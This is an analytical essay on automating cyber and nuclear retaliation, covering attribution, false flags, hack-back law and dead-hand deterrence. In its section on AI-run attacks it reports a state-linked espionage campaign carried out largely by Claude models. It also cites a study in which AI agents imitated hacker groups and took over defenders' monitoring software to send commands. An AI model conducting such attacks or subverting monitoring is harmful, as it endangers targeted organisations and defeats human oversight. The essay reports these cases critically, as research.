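Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk said attribution was "getting impossible" at the conference where the company presented its findings on the Olympic attack, according to Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*. Governments are more optimistic. After the Turla investigation, the NCSC's director of operations said that even when attackers try to mask their identity, "our capabilities will ultimately identify them", SecurityWeek reported. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that much of the significant activity now has a named culprit.

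The optimists are more convincing about large attacks and long investigations. Kaspersky had to work mainly from computer evidence, which an attacker can forge, while an intelligence agency may also be able to eavesdrop on the attackers. But outsiders cannot easily check the agency's conclusion. The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* notes that states often base their claims on intelligence they will not share, which leaves persistent doubts about how they reached their conclusions.

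A machine that acts in seconds could use some of this intelligence if an agency had collected it beforehand. Dutch media reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had got inside the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014 and watched it attack the US State Department. An agency with such access could give a machine a list of the servers the group controlled, and the machine could immediately recognise an attack from those servers.

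In the Turla case, a machine with a correct list of Iranian hackers' servers would have blamed Iran for commands that Turla sent from them. Other intelligence would arrive too late for an automatic reply, because an informant may be unable to report for days and an analyst may need weeks to understand an intercepted message. Using a secret source in an automatic reply could also expose it, since an attacker who suffered retaliation within seconds would know that someone had been watching.

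Rid and Buchanan reach a similar conclusion about human investigators. In a serious crisis, political events may move faster than the investigation, and investigators who have less time make worse attributions.

### Attribution by machine learning

Many researchers have tried to automate identifying the group behind a piece of malware. They train a program on samples that human analysts have already attributed, then test it on samples it has not seen. The program learns features such as pieces of text in the files, but it also learns any mistakes in the analysts' attributions.

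*High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (Williams, Sobey and Karafili, 2026) reports tests on about 3,600 malware samples from 12 groups. The best conventional program, which had to name one of the 12 groups every time, reached 91% precision, meaning that about 91 of every 100 names it gave were right. When the researchers left each group in turn out of the training data but kept it in the test, precision fell to 78% on average. It fell to 54% when the missing group was the Gorgon Group, which analysts suspect is based in Pakistan. The program attributed many of that group's samples to two groups linked to Russia, so a government that relied on it to retaliate could have attacked the wrong nuclear-armed country.

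To reduce such errors, Williams and colleagues trained separate detectors for each group and let the program give no answer if no detector was confident enough. On known groups, the strictest version made 87% fewer wrong attributions and only 14% fewer correct ones. When one group was missing from training, it gave no answer for 88% of that group's samples on average, but for only 53% when the missing group was the Gorgon Group.

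In the hardest test, most samples came from 60 groups that were new to the program. It gave no answer for 94% of these samples. The paper reports 95% accuracy on the samples the program classified, but that figure appears to count correct non-answers as successes. The test had 5,615 samples from unfamiliar groups, so the remaining 6% would be about 340 wrong names. The program also named a culprit for 70% of the roughly 900 samples from familiar groups, or about 630. On these numbers, roughly a third of all the names it gave were wrong, which is another case of the base-rate problem.

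Other programs have similar or higher reported scores on easier problems. *Cyber Threat Hunting* (2025) reports 95% accuracy for a program trained on threat-intelligence documents, which analysts write after doing much of the investigation. The program might help an analyst search old cases, but it could not replace the investigation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) lists malware-based methods with precision of 85% to 94%, none of which allow for unknown groups. The survey warns that false flags could mislead one of these methods, because attackers can change the addresses and types of malware it relies on.

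Adamov and Carlsson tested eight standard classifiers on WhisperGate, a real attack with a false flag pointing to Poland. They gave each classifier the attack's technical traces and a choice of ten groups. Only three chose the correct group, the one that corresponds to Unit 29155. The other five chose Sandworm, several of them with very high probability, in one case 94%. None of the eight blamed Poland, but Polish hackers were not among the choices.

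Adamov and Carlsson also asked ChatGPT for the five most likely culprits. It gave Sandworm 80%, another Russian group 70%, and three more groups between 55% and 65%. These probabilities add up to 330%, so they can't all be right if only one group was responsible. The data also included the name WhisperGate, so the model may have been repeating what companies had published about the attack, including their early mistakes. Adamov and Carlsson found stronger evidence for the right unit after they fine-tuned the model or gave it additional intelligence, and they conclude that AI can solve the attribution problem. Their result supports the narrower conclusion that a model can help once investigators have gathered the right information.

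These results show little about how the program would handle an attacker who tries to fool it, because Williams and colleagues did not test planted evidence. *Identifying Authorship Style in Malicious Binaries* (2021) found that few studies did, and distinguished three aims an attacker might have: to leave no recognisable style, to look like anyone else, or to look like one chosen victim. The last is the false flag that matters most for retaliation. *Adversarial Binaries for Authorship Identification* (2018) had already shown that altered compiled programs can make classifiers give misleading results, and *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019) showed that software can automatically forge another author's style in source code. An attacker who obtained a copy of the classifier could keep altering the malware until the classifier attributed it to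 the chosen victim.

### When AI carries out the attack

AI-run attacks weaken some of the clues that human analysts and these programs use. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used its Claude models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work against about 30 targets, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

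An AI agent can work at any hour, so its activity need not reveal a time zone. It can also write fluently in many languages, which removes the awkward phrases that sometimes help identify an author. The people who direct the agent may still choose targets or review results during office hours, but they leave far fewer traces than they would by typing every command.

Programming style may now identify the AI model that wrote the code rather than the attacker who used it. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) finds structural patterns that reveal which model wrote a piece of code, but millions of people may use the same model. AI can also rewrite human code to hide its author's style. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (Pordanesh and Tan, 2026) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that keeping the altered programs working was difficult.

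AI also makes it easier to imitate another group's methods. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to behave like five known groups from Russia, China and North Korea. All ten attacks on a simulated company network succeeded, and 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used were in the public profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues, several of whom work for a security company that sells such agents, argue that this undermines attribution based on technique.

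That probably overstates the result, because matching a public list of techniques is easier than convincing an intelligence agency. In eight of the ten attacks, the agents also took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to send their commands, a technique that was not in any of the profiles. An analyst who knew of this pattern might recognise the AI system behind all five disguises, but would still not know who was using it.

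If an attacker used an AI model, the company that runs it is a new source of evidence. The company may have the attacker's instructions, account details and payment records, and its software could search them within seconds. However, an attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computers leaves no such records with the developer.

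## Automated replies to cyberattack, from blocking to striking back

Defenders can block a cyberattack without knowing who ordered it, but some other replies require more knowledge. How much the defender has to know, and how much harm a mistake does, depends on how far the reply reaches:

| Reply | What the defender must get right | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the traffic | The traffic is harmful | A customer cannot connect for a while |
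| Isolate one of the defender's own machines | An intruder controls the machine | Staff lose a service until someone reconnects it |
| Mislead the intruder with decoys | The visitor has no business there | Security staff waste an afternoon watching a colleague |
| Seize or disable an outside server | The server is part of the attack, and nothing important depends on it | The owner and other users lose their services |
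| Damage the attacker's systems | Who the attacker is, and which systems are theirs | An uninvolved company or country suffers an attack |

Who a mistake harms also depends on whose server is disabled. A company that wrongly cuts off its own server suffers the outage itself, but it knows what the server was for and can reconnect it. If it wrongly disables someone else's server, the owner suffers the outage, and the company may never learn what it disrupted.

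### Blocking, and how attackers can misuse it

Automatic blocking is routine. A firewall compares each packet of data with a list of rules and drops packets that break them. Many security programs also add new rules automatically. If 20 wrong passwords come from one address within a minute, the program might block that address for an hour without human approval.

An attacker can turn automatic blocking against the network's owner by forging the return address on hostile packets. A forged address rarely works in a two-way connection, but some kinds of attack need no reply, and some networks pass packets on without checking the address. For example, an attacker could send a shop's firewall a burst of hostile packets bearing the address of the company that processes the shop's card payments. The firewall would block that address, and the shop could no longer take cards, even though the attacker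 had not broken into anything.

Administrators can reduce this risk by listing addresses that the program must never block, having it block a sender only after a full two-way connection, or making blocks expire after a few minutes. But some attacks don't need a forged address. If a system locks an account after several wrong passwords, anyone who knows the username can lock the owner out by repeatedly entering wrong ones.

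A forged return address causes only an outage if the program responds by blocking that address, but if the program struck back at it, the forger could choose the target of the counterattack.

### Isolating machines and setting decoys

Isolating a machine means cutting its network connections, usually leaving one open so that security staff can examine it. This can be worthwhile even when the alarm is probably false. If an hour without a laptop costs $100 and a spreading infection would cost $1 million (both invented figures), isolating it saves money on average whenever the chance of such an infection is above about 1 in 10,000. Isolation is harder to justify for a computer that runs a hospital ward or a power station, because an hour without it could be dangerous.

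Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem that makes most intrusion alarms false. A honeypot is a computer set up only to attract intruders, and a canary token is a fake file or password that raises an alarm when somebody uses it. Staff have no reason to touch either, so a much larger share of their alarms will be real. Software can also steer an intruder into a fake copy of the network and record what they do there.

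Decoys normally stay on the defender's own systems. *License to Hack*, a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists decoys such as honeypots and canary tokens as "active defense" and advises companies to audit their use of them. Such an audit seems wise because a decoy file that ran a program on the thief's computer would be a form of hacking back.

### Disabling other people's servers

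Companies already use legal means to take down criminals' servers. Microsoft has a unit for this work and Google recently set one up, according to *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Even careful takedowns can go wrong, as in 2014, when Microsoft disabled thousands of unrelated internet domains while acting against two botnets, or networks of hijacked computers (Zetter 2014, *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously*).

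Government hackers may have made a bigger mistake in Syria. Edward Snowden said an intelligence officer told him that the NSA tried in 2012 to plant spying software in a core router at a major Syrian internet provider. The router stopped working, he said, and Syria lost its connection to the internet. The account is second-hand, and the NSA declined to comment on it. If it is true, skilled people with time to prepare still disabled a router that a whole country relied on.

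A program that picked its target within a second would need to know beforehand what depended on each machine. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was working on something similar in its five-year, $110 million Plan X program. Zetter writes that the program's goals included mapping the entire internet and launching attacks from scenarios programmed in advance. Such a map would help, but it could not easily show recent changes, such as a hospital moving its patient records to a different server.

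### What Snowden said about MonsterMind

The best-known proposal for an automatic counterattack is MonsterMind, which Snowden described to *Wired* in 2014. According to *Edward Snowden the Most Wanted Man in the World*, Transcend's reprint of James Bamford's *Wired* article, the software would look for traffic patterns that indicated a foreign cyberattack, block the attack from entering the United States, and "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

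Zetter, covering the same interview for Wired, was more cautious. She wrote that MonsterMind could one day strike back automatically, and that Snowden did not specify whether it would disable the attacking computer or only the malicious tools on it. Snowden said the program was in development when he left his job in 2013, but Zetter thought it was unclear whether it existed.

SecurityWeek reported that "a leaked document showed" the NSA was developing MonsterMind. That is a stronger claim than Wired's, since Bamford's passage on the program quotes no document and Zetter attributes the details to Snowden. The NSA neither confirmed nor denied the program to either writer. The public evidence is therefore one well-placed witness's description of a plan, and it does not show that MonsterMind ever struck anyone.

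Zetter notes that a counterstrike might do more than blocking to prevent further attempts, because an attacker whose code is blocked can alter it and try again. Snowden objected that the system might hit innocent people, and that the NSA would have to intercept all traffic entering the country to find the attacks. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer Zetter interviewed, answered part of the first objection. He said nearly all attacks go through innocent users' machines, and nobody would build such a system without knowing that. He still thought hacking back was problematic.

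### The hospital, hop by hop

The mistaken strike on a Russian hospital that Snowden imagined could happen like this:

1. Someone in China breaks into a poorly protected server at the hospital.
2. They send the server an instruction. These packets carry the address of the computer in China, but they go only to the hospital.
3. The server opens a new connection to an American power company and sends it malicious code. These packets carry the hospital's address.
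4. Software at the American border recognises the code and drops it. It looks up the address and finds that it is in Russia.
5. The software disables the server at that address, and the hospital loses whatever ran on it, perhaps its laboratory results.
6. The attacker notices that the server has stopped answering and moves to another one.

The software was technically correct that the code was malicious and that the hospital's server sent it. But the power company was already safe from that code after step 4, so the strike in step 5 gave it no further protection from it.

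Snowden also said that attacks can be "spoofed", which suggests a second version in which the attacker sends packets straight from China with the hospital's address forged on them. The hospital's server has no part in this attack, so disabling it would not stop the packets.

A large botnet makes it much more likely that a counterstrike will hit something important. Suppose an attack comes from 1,000 hijacked computers, and 1 in 500 of them supports a vital service (an invented figure). If the software disables them all, the chance that it hits at least one vital service is

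1 − (499/500)^1000 ≈ 86%.

### What international law allows

A state that disables a server in another country may be violating that country's rights, so it needs a legal justification. The usual justification is that the act is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking its obligations. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state may direct countermeasures only against the state responsible for the original wrong. They must be proportionate and must aim to end the wrong or obtain reparation, not to punish. The injured state should normally first call on the other state to stop, though it may take urgent measures to preserve its rights.

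In the hospital example, Russia did not carry out the attack, so the United States could not justify the strike as a countermeasure against Russia. If the Chinese government had ordered the attack, the United States could take countermeasures against China, but that would not excuse the harm to Russia. A state can also be at fault for knowingly letting attackers use its territory, but Russia could hardly have known about the hijacked server in the fraction of a second before the reply.

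Most authorities hold that the state bears the risk of being wrong. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that acts on its own mistaken assessment may be held responsible. Some lawyers would excuse a reasonable mistake, but it would be hard to call a mistake reasonable if the state had programmed its software to treat the last address in a chain as the culprit.

A state can instead plead necessity, which excuses an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the state it affects, and the state pleading necessity must not have contributed to the danger. A state excused by necessity may still owe compensation.

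A state can make this plea without identifying the attacker, because it depends on the danger and not on anyone's guilt. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that a state could rely on it even when the source of an attack is unclear. The plea therefore looks better suited to an automatic reply, which has to come before any investigation.

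But the other conditions are hard for software to satisfy. Designers could meet the requirement of grave danger by limiting the system to attacks on power grids and similar targets. They would have much more trouble showing that a strike was the only way to stop an attack that a filter had already blocked. And if the server belonged to a hospital, disabling it might well damage an essential interest of the country where the hospital is. A defender relying on necessity would not need to identify the attack's sponsor, but it would have to know a good deal about the machine it was disabling.

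### What governments now permit

Japan's Active Cyber Defense Act, which parliament passed on 16 May 2025, gives the police and military wide powers to act against servers abroad. The law explicitly lets them infiltrate and neutralise hostile servers, according to The Record, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* explains that this includes foreign servers that attackers use as staging grounds. Jiji Press's *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026) gives deleting harmful programs from such servers as an example. The authorities may act once they detect signs that a serious attack is coming.

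Operations began on 1 October 2026, but Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) reports that the government's authority to collect and act on communications data starts only on 23 November 2027. Until then, officials will have to find hostile servers mainly through other sources, such as the incident reports that operators of critical infrastructure must now file. Recorded Future expects the main difficulty to be connecting clues fast enough to identify a wider campaign.

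In October hackers broke into the trading servers of GMO, a Japanese company, demanded money and threatened more than 70 brokers. Stan (2026), in *GMO asks Japan for active cyber defence after hack*, reports that GMO refused to pay and asked the government to use its new active cyber defence powers. By law, designated officers rather than software carry out these operations, and they normally need an independent committee's approval first.

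In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, with no exception for victims who hack back. In August 2025 a congressman introduced a bill to revive letters of marque, the licences governments once gave to private warships, for use against hackers. Congress had not acted on it by the time Bloomberg Government published *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*. In its March 2026 strategy, the administration promised companies a larger role in offensive operations, but as partners of the government. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) stresses that the strategy did not endorse companies hacking back on their own.

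The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum President Trump issued on 12 August 2026, goes further. It creates a program in which vetted American companies may spy on, disrupt or destroy the computers of foreign criminal groups. A director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must review each operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure people, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. The departments may also require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract.

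The memorandum excludes as targets any groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction, but officials are to assume that a group is neither unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. A lack of evidence about a sponsor therefore makes an operation easier to approve. CSIS warns that criminal and state hackers overlap so much, especially in Russia, that telling them apart could take months. CSIS also reads the memorandum as forbidding operations against any state-associated group, but the wording is narrower, and a gang that works for a government only part of the time might still qualify as a target.

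If an operation goes beyond its approved limits, the company must stop and report it. The memorandum gives three examples, all involving American people or systems. The limits of a particular operation could still protect a foreign hospital, but the published text does not mention such cases.

Companies could not run an automatic system like MonsterMind under the program, because every operation needs written approval first. The program could still use some automation, since the memorandum encourages officials to use it to streamline the work. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that AI agents could exceed their approved limits "at machine speed". *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October the government was still choosing the program's leaders and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies.

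The rules for US agencies are less clear. Cyber Command works under military law and the spy agencies under intelligence law, and much of their guidance is secret. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", does not apply to cyber weapons. It is therefore not publicly known whether an agency may let software strike back by itself.

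### Stopping the machine without blaming anyone

The argument for automatic counterstrikes has become stronger as AI has taken over more of the attacker's work. A Japanese-led investigation found about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October 2026, and most of the servers held AI tools that search for weaknesses and steal configuration files (The Straits Times, *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks*, 2026). The analyst Ken Sajo warned that such attacks were still at an early stage and would become more sophisticated. If an AI agent can break in and do damage before an analyst has read the first alert, people may have to leave at least the first reply to software.

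Defenders can also argue that a limited reply avoids the problem of attribution, because the software would only stop the machine sending the attack and would not punish anyone, just as a passer-by may stop a runaway lorry without finding out who released the brake.

This works well if the attacker owns or rents the machine and uses it for nothing else. If the machine belongs to a bystander, the defender still does not need to know who sponsored the attack, but does need to know what else the machine does. Software that has only an internet address often cannot distinguish a spare server from one that a hospital depends on.

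The need for speed is also mostly a reason to block, because blocking protects the victim within milliseconds. Floods of traffic are harder to block, because they can fill the victim's connection before the packets reach its firewall. A firm with a 1-gigabit line gains nothing by dropping packets at its own end of a 100-gigabit flood. But its internet provider can drop them further upstream, without either of them breaking into anyone's computer.

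Disabling the source of an attack can protect other victims, while blocking the attack at one company protects only that company. But the protection may be brief if the attacker has many servers. If the attacker takes a minute to switch to a new server, the defender would have to disable 1,440 servers to keep the attacker offline for a day, and many of those servers might belong to bystanders.

A gentler response to hijacked machines is to remove the hackers' software. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had done this on hundreds of American home and office routers hijacked by Chinese hackers. A court had authorised the operation, the FBI had tested its commands on the same router models beforehand, and owners could undo some of the changes by restarting the router. The FBI did not need to know who had sponsored the hackers to delete their software. Once people have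 obtained court approval and tested the commands, a program could reasonably repeat the repair on other routers of the same model, within the court's limits.

The hospital's server would be a much harder case. It is outside an American court's jurisdiction, and the software could not have tested its commands on an identical system. Even an attempt to delete only the malicious code could disable the server, as the NSA's hackers reportedly did to the Syrian router. Warning the hospital or its internet provider would take longer, but in the meantime the filter would protect the power company from the code it had recognised.

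## Whether automation makes a threat more believable

A filter can protect a power company from malicious code, but no country can reliably stop a large nuclear missile attack, so countries have to persuade their enemies not to launch one. The main argument for automating nuclear retaliation is that enemies would find the threat of retaliation easier to believe.

The argument for automation is that a country can sensibly threaten retaliation that would be senseless to carry out, as long as nobody can withdraw the threat. Once an attack has ruined the country, its leader may decide not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill millions of people abroad without bringing anyone back and might provoke a second wave against whatever is left. The leader may also be dead, along with everyone else who could give the order. An enemy can work this out beforehand, and if it expects no retaliation,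 it has much less reason to hold back. If a machine will retaliate regardless of what anyone feels at the time, the enemy can no longer count on the leader's reluctance or death, so it does not attack and the machine never fires.

Deterrence requires that p × C > G, and automation is meant to raise p, the chance of retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy sees a 60% chance that the leadership will survive and a 70% chance that survivors will retaliate. Then p is 42%, and a machine that works 95% of the time would raise it to 95%. But if the harm from retaliation, C, is 100 times the enemy's gain from attacking, G, any p above 1% is enough to deter, and the machine adds no deterrence. It matters only if the enemy is almost sure of escaping retaliation, or is desperate enough to accept terrible odds.

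In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, Thomas Schelling argues that a threat to defend another country is harder to make credible than a threat to defend one's own. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, he wrote, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would fire its missiles for France. On this view, automation is least needed when a country threatens to retaliate for an attack on itself.

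### Kahn's doomsday machine

In 1960, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, took the argument to its extreme by imagining a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, whose only function was to kill everyone on Earth (reprinted by Air Force Magazine as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, 2014). It would sit deep underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States. The computer would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn thought that, coding errors aside, the device would seem the ideal deterrent to a direct attack.

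He then imagined using the machine against lesser offences. The United States would publish a list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union and program the computer to destroy the world if it detected one. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own list, and the first item on each list would probably forbid the other side from having a doomsday machine.

Kahn meant the doomsday machine as a caricature and rejected it. According to the Hudson Institute, the research organisation he later co-founded, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine fails badly on control because, if deterrence fails, it "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He also objected to giving leaders control of the trigger, because a few individuals would then hold the power of life and death over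 the whole world. He expected most decision-makers to prefer a large risk of surprise attack to building such a machine.

An automated missile force is closer to what Kahn called a Homicide Pact Machine, in which each side automatically destroys the other, so nobody is killed by their own country's weapons. He thought it had many of the same drawbacks in a milder form, but was more dangerous in one respect, because some people no longer found the idea bizarre.

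### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling showed that a threat can work even if it is not certain to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, retell his example of two mountaineers roped together. If one climber threatens to jump unless the other gives in, the threat is hard to believe, because both would die. But the climber making the threat can step closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in to end the danger. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

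In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) works out how large such a threat should be. Suppose the threatener gains 1 if the enemy complies, and the enemy gains 1 if it defies the threat and nothing happens. If the threatener carries out the threat, the enemy loses X and the threatener loses Y. Let π be the chance that the threatener carries it out after defiance. Defiance is then worth (1 − π) − πX to the enemy, so the enemy should comply if

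π > 1 / (1 + X).

The threat may also go off by accident after the enemy has complied. Schelling supposes that the chance of this is proportional to π, like a watchdog that bites more innocent passers-by the readier it is to bite intruders. If the chance is απ, the threat is worth making only if

απ < 1 / (1 + Y).

Suppose each side would lose 99 times what is at stake if war broke out, and α is 0.1. The enemy should comply once π is above 1%. A threat that is certain to be carried out has a 10% chance of going off by accident, ten times the highest acceptable level. A threat with a 2% chance of being carried out has only a 0.2% chance of going off by accident and still works. On these assumptions, a machine that is certain to retaliate makes the threat far stronger than it needs to be and raises the risk of an accident.

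The weak point is the assumption of proportionality. An engineer could try to build a machine that always retaliates after a real attack and almost never fires by mistake, but a threshold low enough to detect every attack usually lets through more false alarms.

### The call for an American dead hand

In the best-known modern proposal, *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin argue mainly that leaders have less and less time to decide how to respond to an attack. Missiles had already cut the warning of a Soviet attack from hours to minutes, and Russia and China have since worked on weapons that are faster or harder to detect. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who estimated that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. They feared that a president would soon be unable to assess an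 attack, choose a reply and send the order in time, and that an enemy who saw this might be tempted to strike.

Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved replies and direct the forces. They pointed out that this goes beyond Perimeter because the system would assess the incoming threat itself. The system would also lack Perimeter's best safeguard, waiting for nuclear explosions, because responding before a missile arrives in six minutes would require acting on early warning.

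Lowther and McGiffin offered the system as one of four options. The others were forces that could absorb a first strike, a policy of striking first if intelligence indicated a coming attack, and new missiles near Russia and China to put their leaders under the same time pressure. They conceded that AI cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, the way a program learns the board game Go.

Within weeks, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gave the official response. He said he had read the article, and "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not.'" According to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019), he called himself the strongest proponent of AI in the Defense Department but made an exception for nuclear command and control. In 2025, by then retired, Shanahan still wanted only human leaders to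 make launch decisions.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the premise that new weapons leave leaders less time to respond. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle can manoeuvre, but over a long distance it is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders would have more warning. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, cannot reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. O'Brien accepted that cruise missiles fired from submarines could threaten Washington, but they could also do so during the Cold War.

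This is a good answer to the claim that new weapons have transformed the problem, but a weaker answer to the fear of decapitation, because the vulnerability remains even if it isn't new. O'Brien's other objection is harder to answer. A Go program always has accurate data on where the pieces are, whereas an enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war and destroy some of those sensors once it began.

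In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complained that critics had turned the article into a straw man. He wrote that sceptics expect AI to be perfect, although people also make mistakes under stress, and that layers of checks had prevented disaster so far. AI would need the same layers. That is reasonable, but each check takes time, and the proposal assumes there is too little of it.

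Most scholars who see benefits in nuclear AI still do not endorse automated launch. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argue that AI can strengthen nuclear stability but want a "human in the loop" for every decision to use a weapon.

### What the British public and members of parliament thought

No state has openly made an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so there are no historical cases to study. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, instead ran three survey experiments, with 800 British citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament in October 2024.

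All respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Each citizen read one version, chosen at random, while the members of parliament read both in random order. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened, and said whether Britain should join the intervention.

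| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO intervened | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No significant change | About 9 points higher |
| Expected chance of nuclear use by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

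In an August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that the public's expectation of nuclear use rose by over 13 points, which may be the figure from the 2024 survey. In the 2023 survey, the share of citizens who strongly opposed intervening rose from 10.9% to 20%, but between 42% and 47% still supported intervening.

The members of parliament became more willing to back down, even though they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to give voters for backing down. Both explanations differ from the classic argument, in which the enemy backs down because it thinks retaliation has become more likely. Even among the public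 in 2023, that belief accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down.

The effect on parliament is also small in absolute terms, since nine percentage points of 117 people is about ten or eleven members. Respondents had first read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control raised members' opposition to intervening by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating the threat added another 0.18. A leader could therefore get most of the combined effect by making the threat explicit, without building an automated system.

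The experiments show that the idea of an automated threat can change what people say they would support. But they leave out the hardest step, which is deciding whether to believe the system is switched on. A real government would have to make that judgment, whereas respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. The automated version also included an extra public announcement by Putin, so some of its effect may come from a more emphatic threat. Finally, people answering a questionnaire don't face the fear or responsibility of a real crisis.

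The scenario also did not test retaliation for a nuclear attack, which is the case Lowther and McGiffin were considering. In it, Putin was threatening to use nuclear weapons first, to protect a conquest, and many people would doubt such a threat from a human leader. Most people would find it easier to believe that a country would avenge its own destruction, so automation would probably do less to make that threat more believable.

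### Making an enemy believe in the machine

An automated retaliation system cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists. *Omnicide*, by the former Pentagon consultant Daniel Ellsberg, recounts the plot of *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet leader installs a doomsday machine before telling anyone about it, and a rogue American bomber sets it off. The Soviet Union came close to the same mistake with Perimeter. American intelligence did not recognise what was being tested when the system was tried in 1984.

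A government can easily announce an automated retaliation system, but it would have trouble proving that the system exists. It could invite foreign inspectors to read the code, but they might find a way to disable the system. Schelling had noticed the general problem that evidence proving a threat is real may also help the enemy defeat it. Even after reading the code, inspectors could not rule out a hidden off switch or a second version of the program. A test launch would show that the rockets work, but not that nobody could stop them in a war.

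Bluffing is therefore tempting, since it offers the benefits of the machine without the danger. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically". His colleagues repeated "automatically". Schelling notes that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles able to reach Washington at the time.

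The more governments would bluff about having an automated retaliation system, the less believable an announcement of one is. Suppose 5 governments in 100 have such a system and all 5 announce it. If half of the other 95 bluff, an announcement is about 10% likely to be true. If fear of exposure reduces the number of bluffers to 5, it is 50% likely to be true.

Schwartz and Horowitz reply that partial belief may be enough. In the earlier example, an enemy who thought there was a 10% chance that the machine existed would raise its estimate of p from 42% to about 47%, and one who thought there was a 50% chance would raise its estimate to almost 70%. They also think such claims are becoming easier to believe, because recent progress in AI makes the technology plausible and a government that is losing a war, or that distrusts its own officers, might well take the risk. Spies and intercepted messages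 could also support the claim. These arguments are plausible, but they make the deterrent depend on the enemy's intelligence service finding the right evidence and believing it.

The best reason to doubt that automation makes a threat more believable is that leaders are reluctant to give up control. An enemy could reasonably expect other governments to reject an automatic trigger, as the Soviet General Staff did, and to keep an override whatever they announced. Although the override would make the machine safer, it would also make the threat less credible.

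### A machine that stays quiet

A threat deters only if the enemy is better off complying. If the machine might fire anyway, the enemy has less to gain by holding back. Let q be the chance that the machine launches by mistake when the enemy has not attacked. The enemy now loses qC on average even if it does nothing, so attacking does not pay if

(p − q) × C > G.

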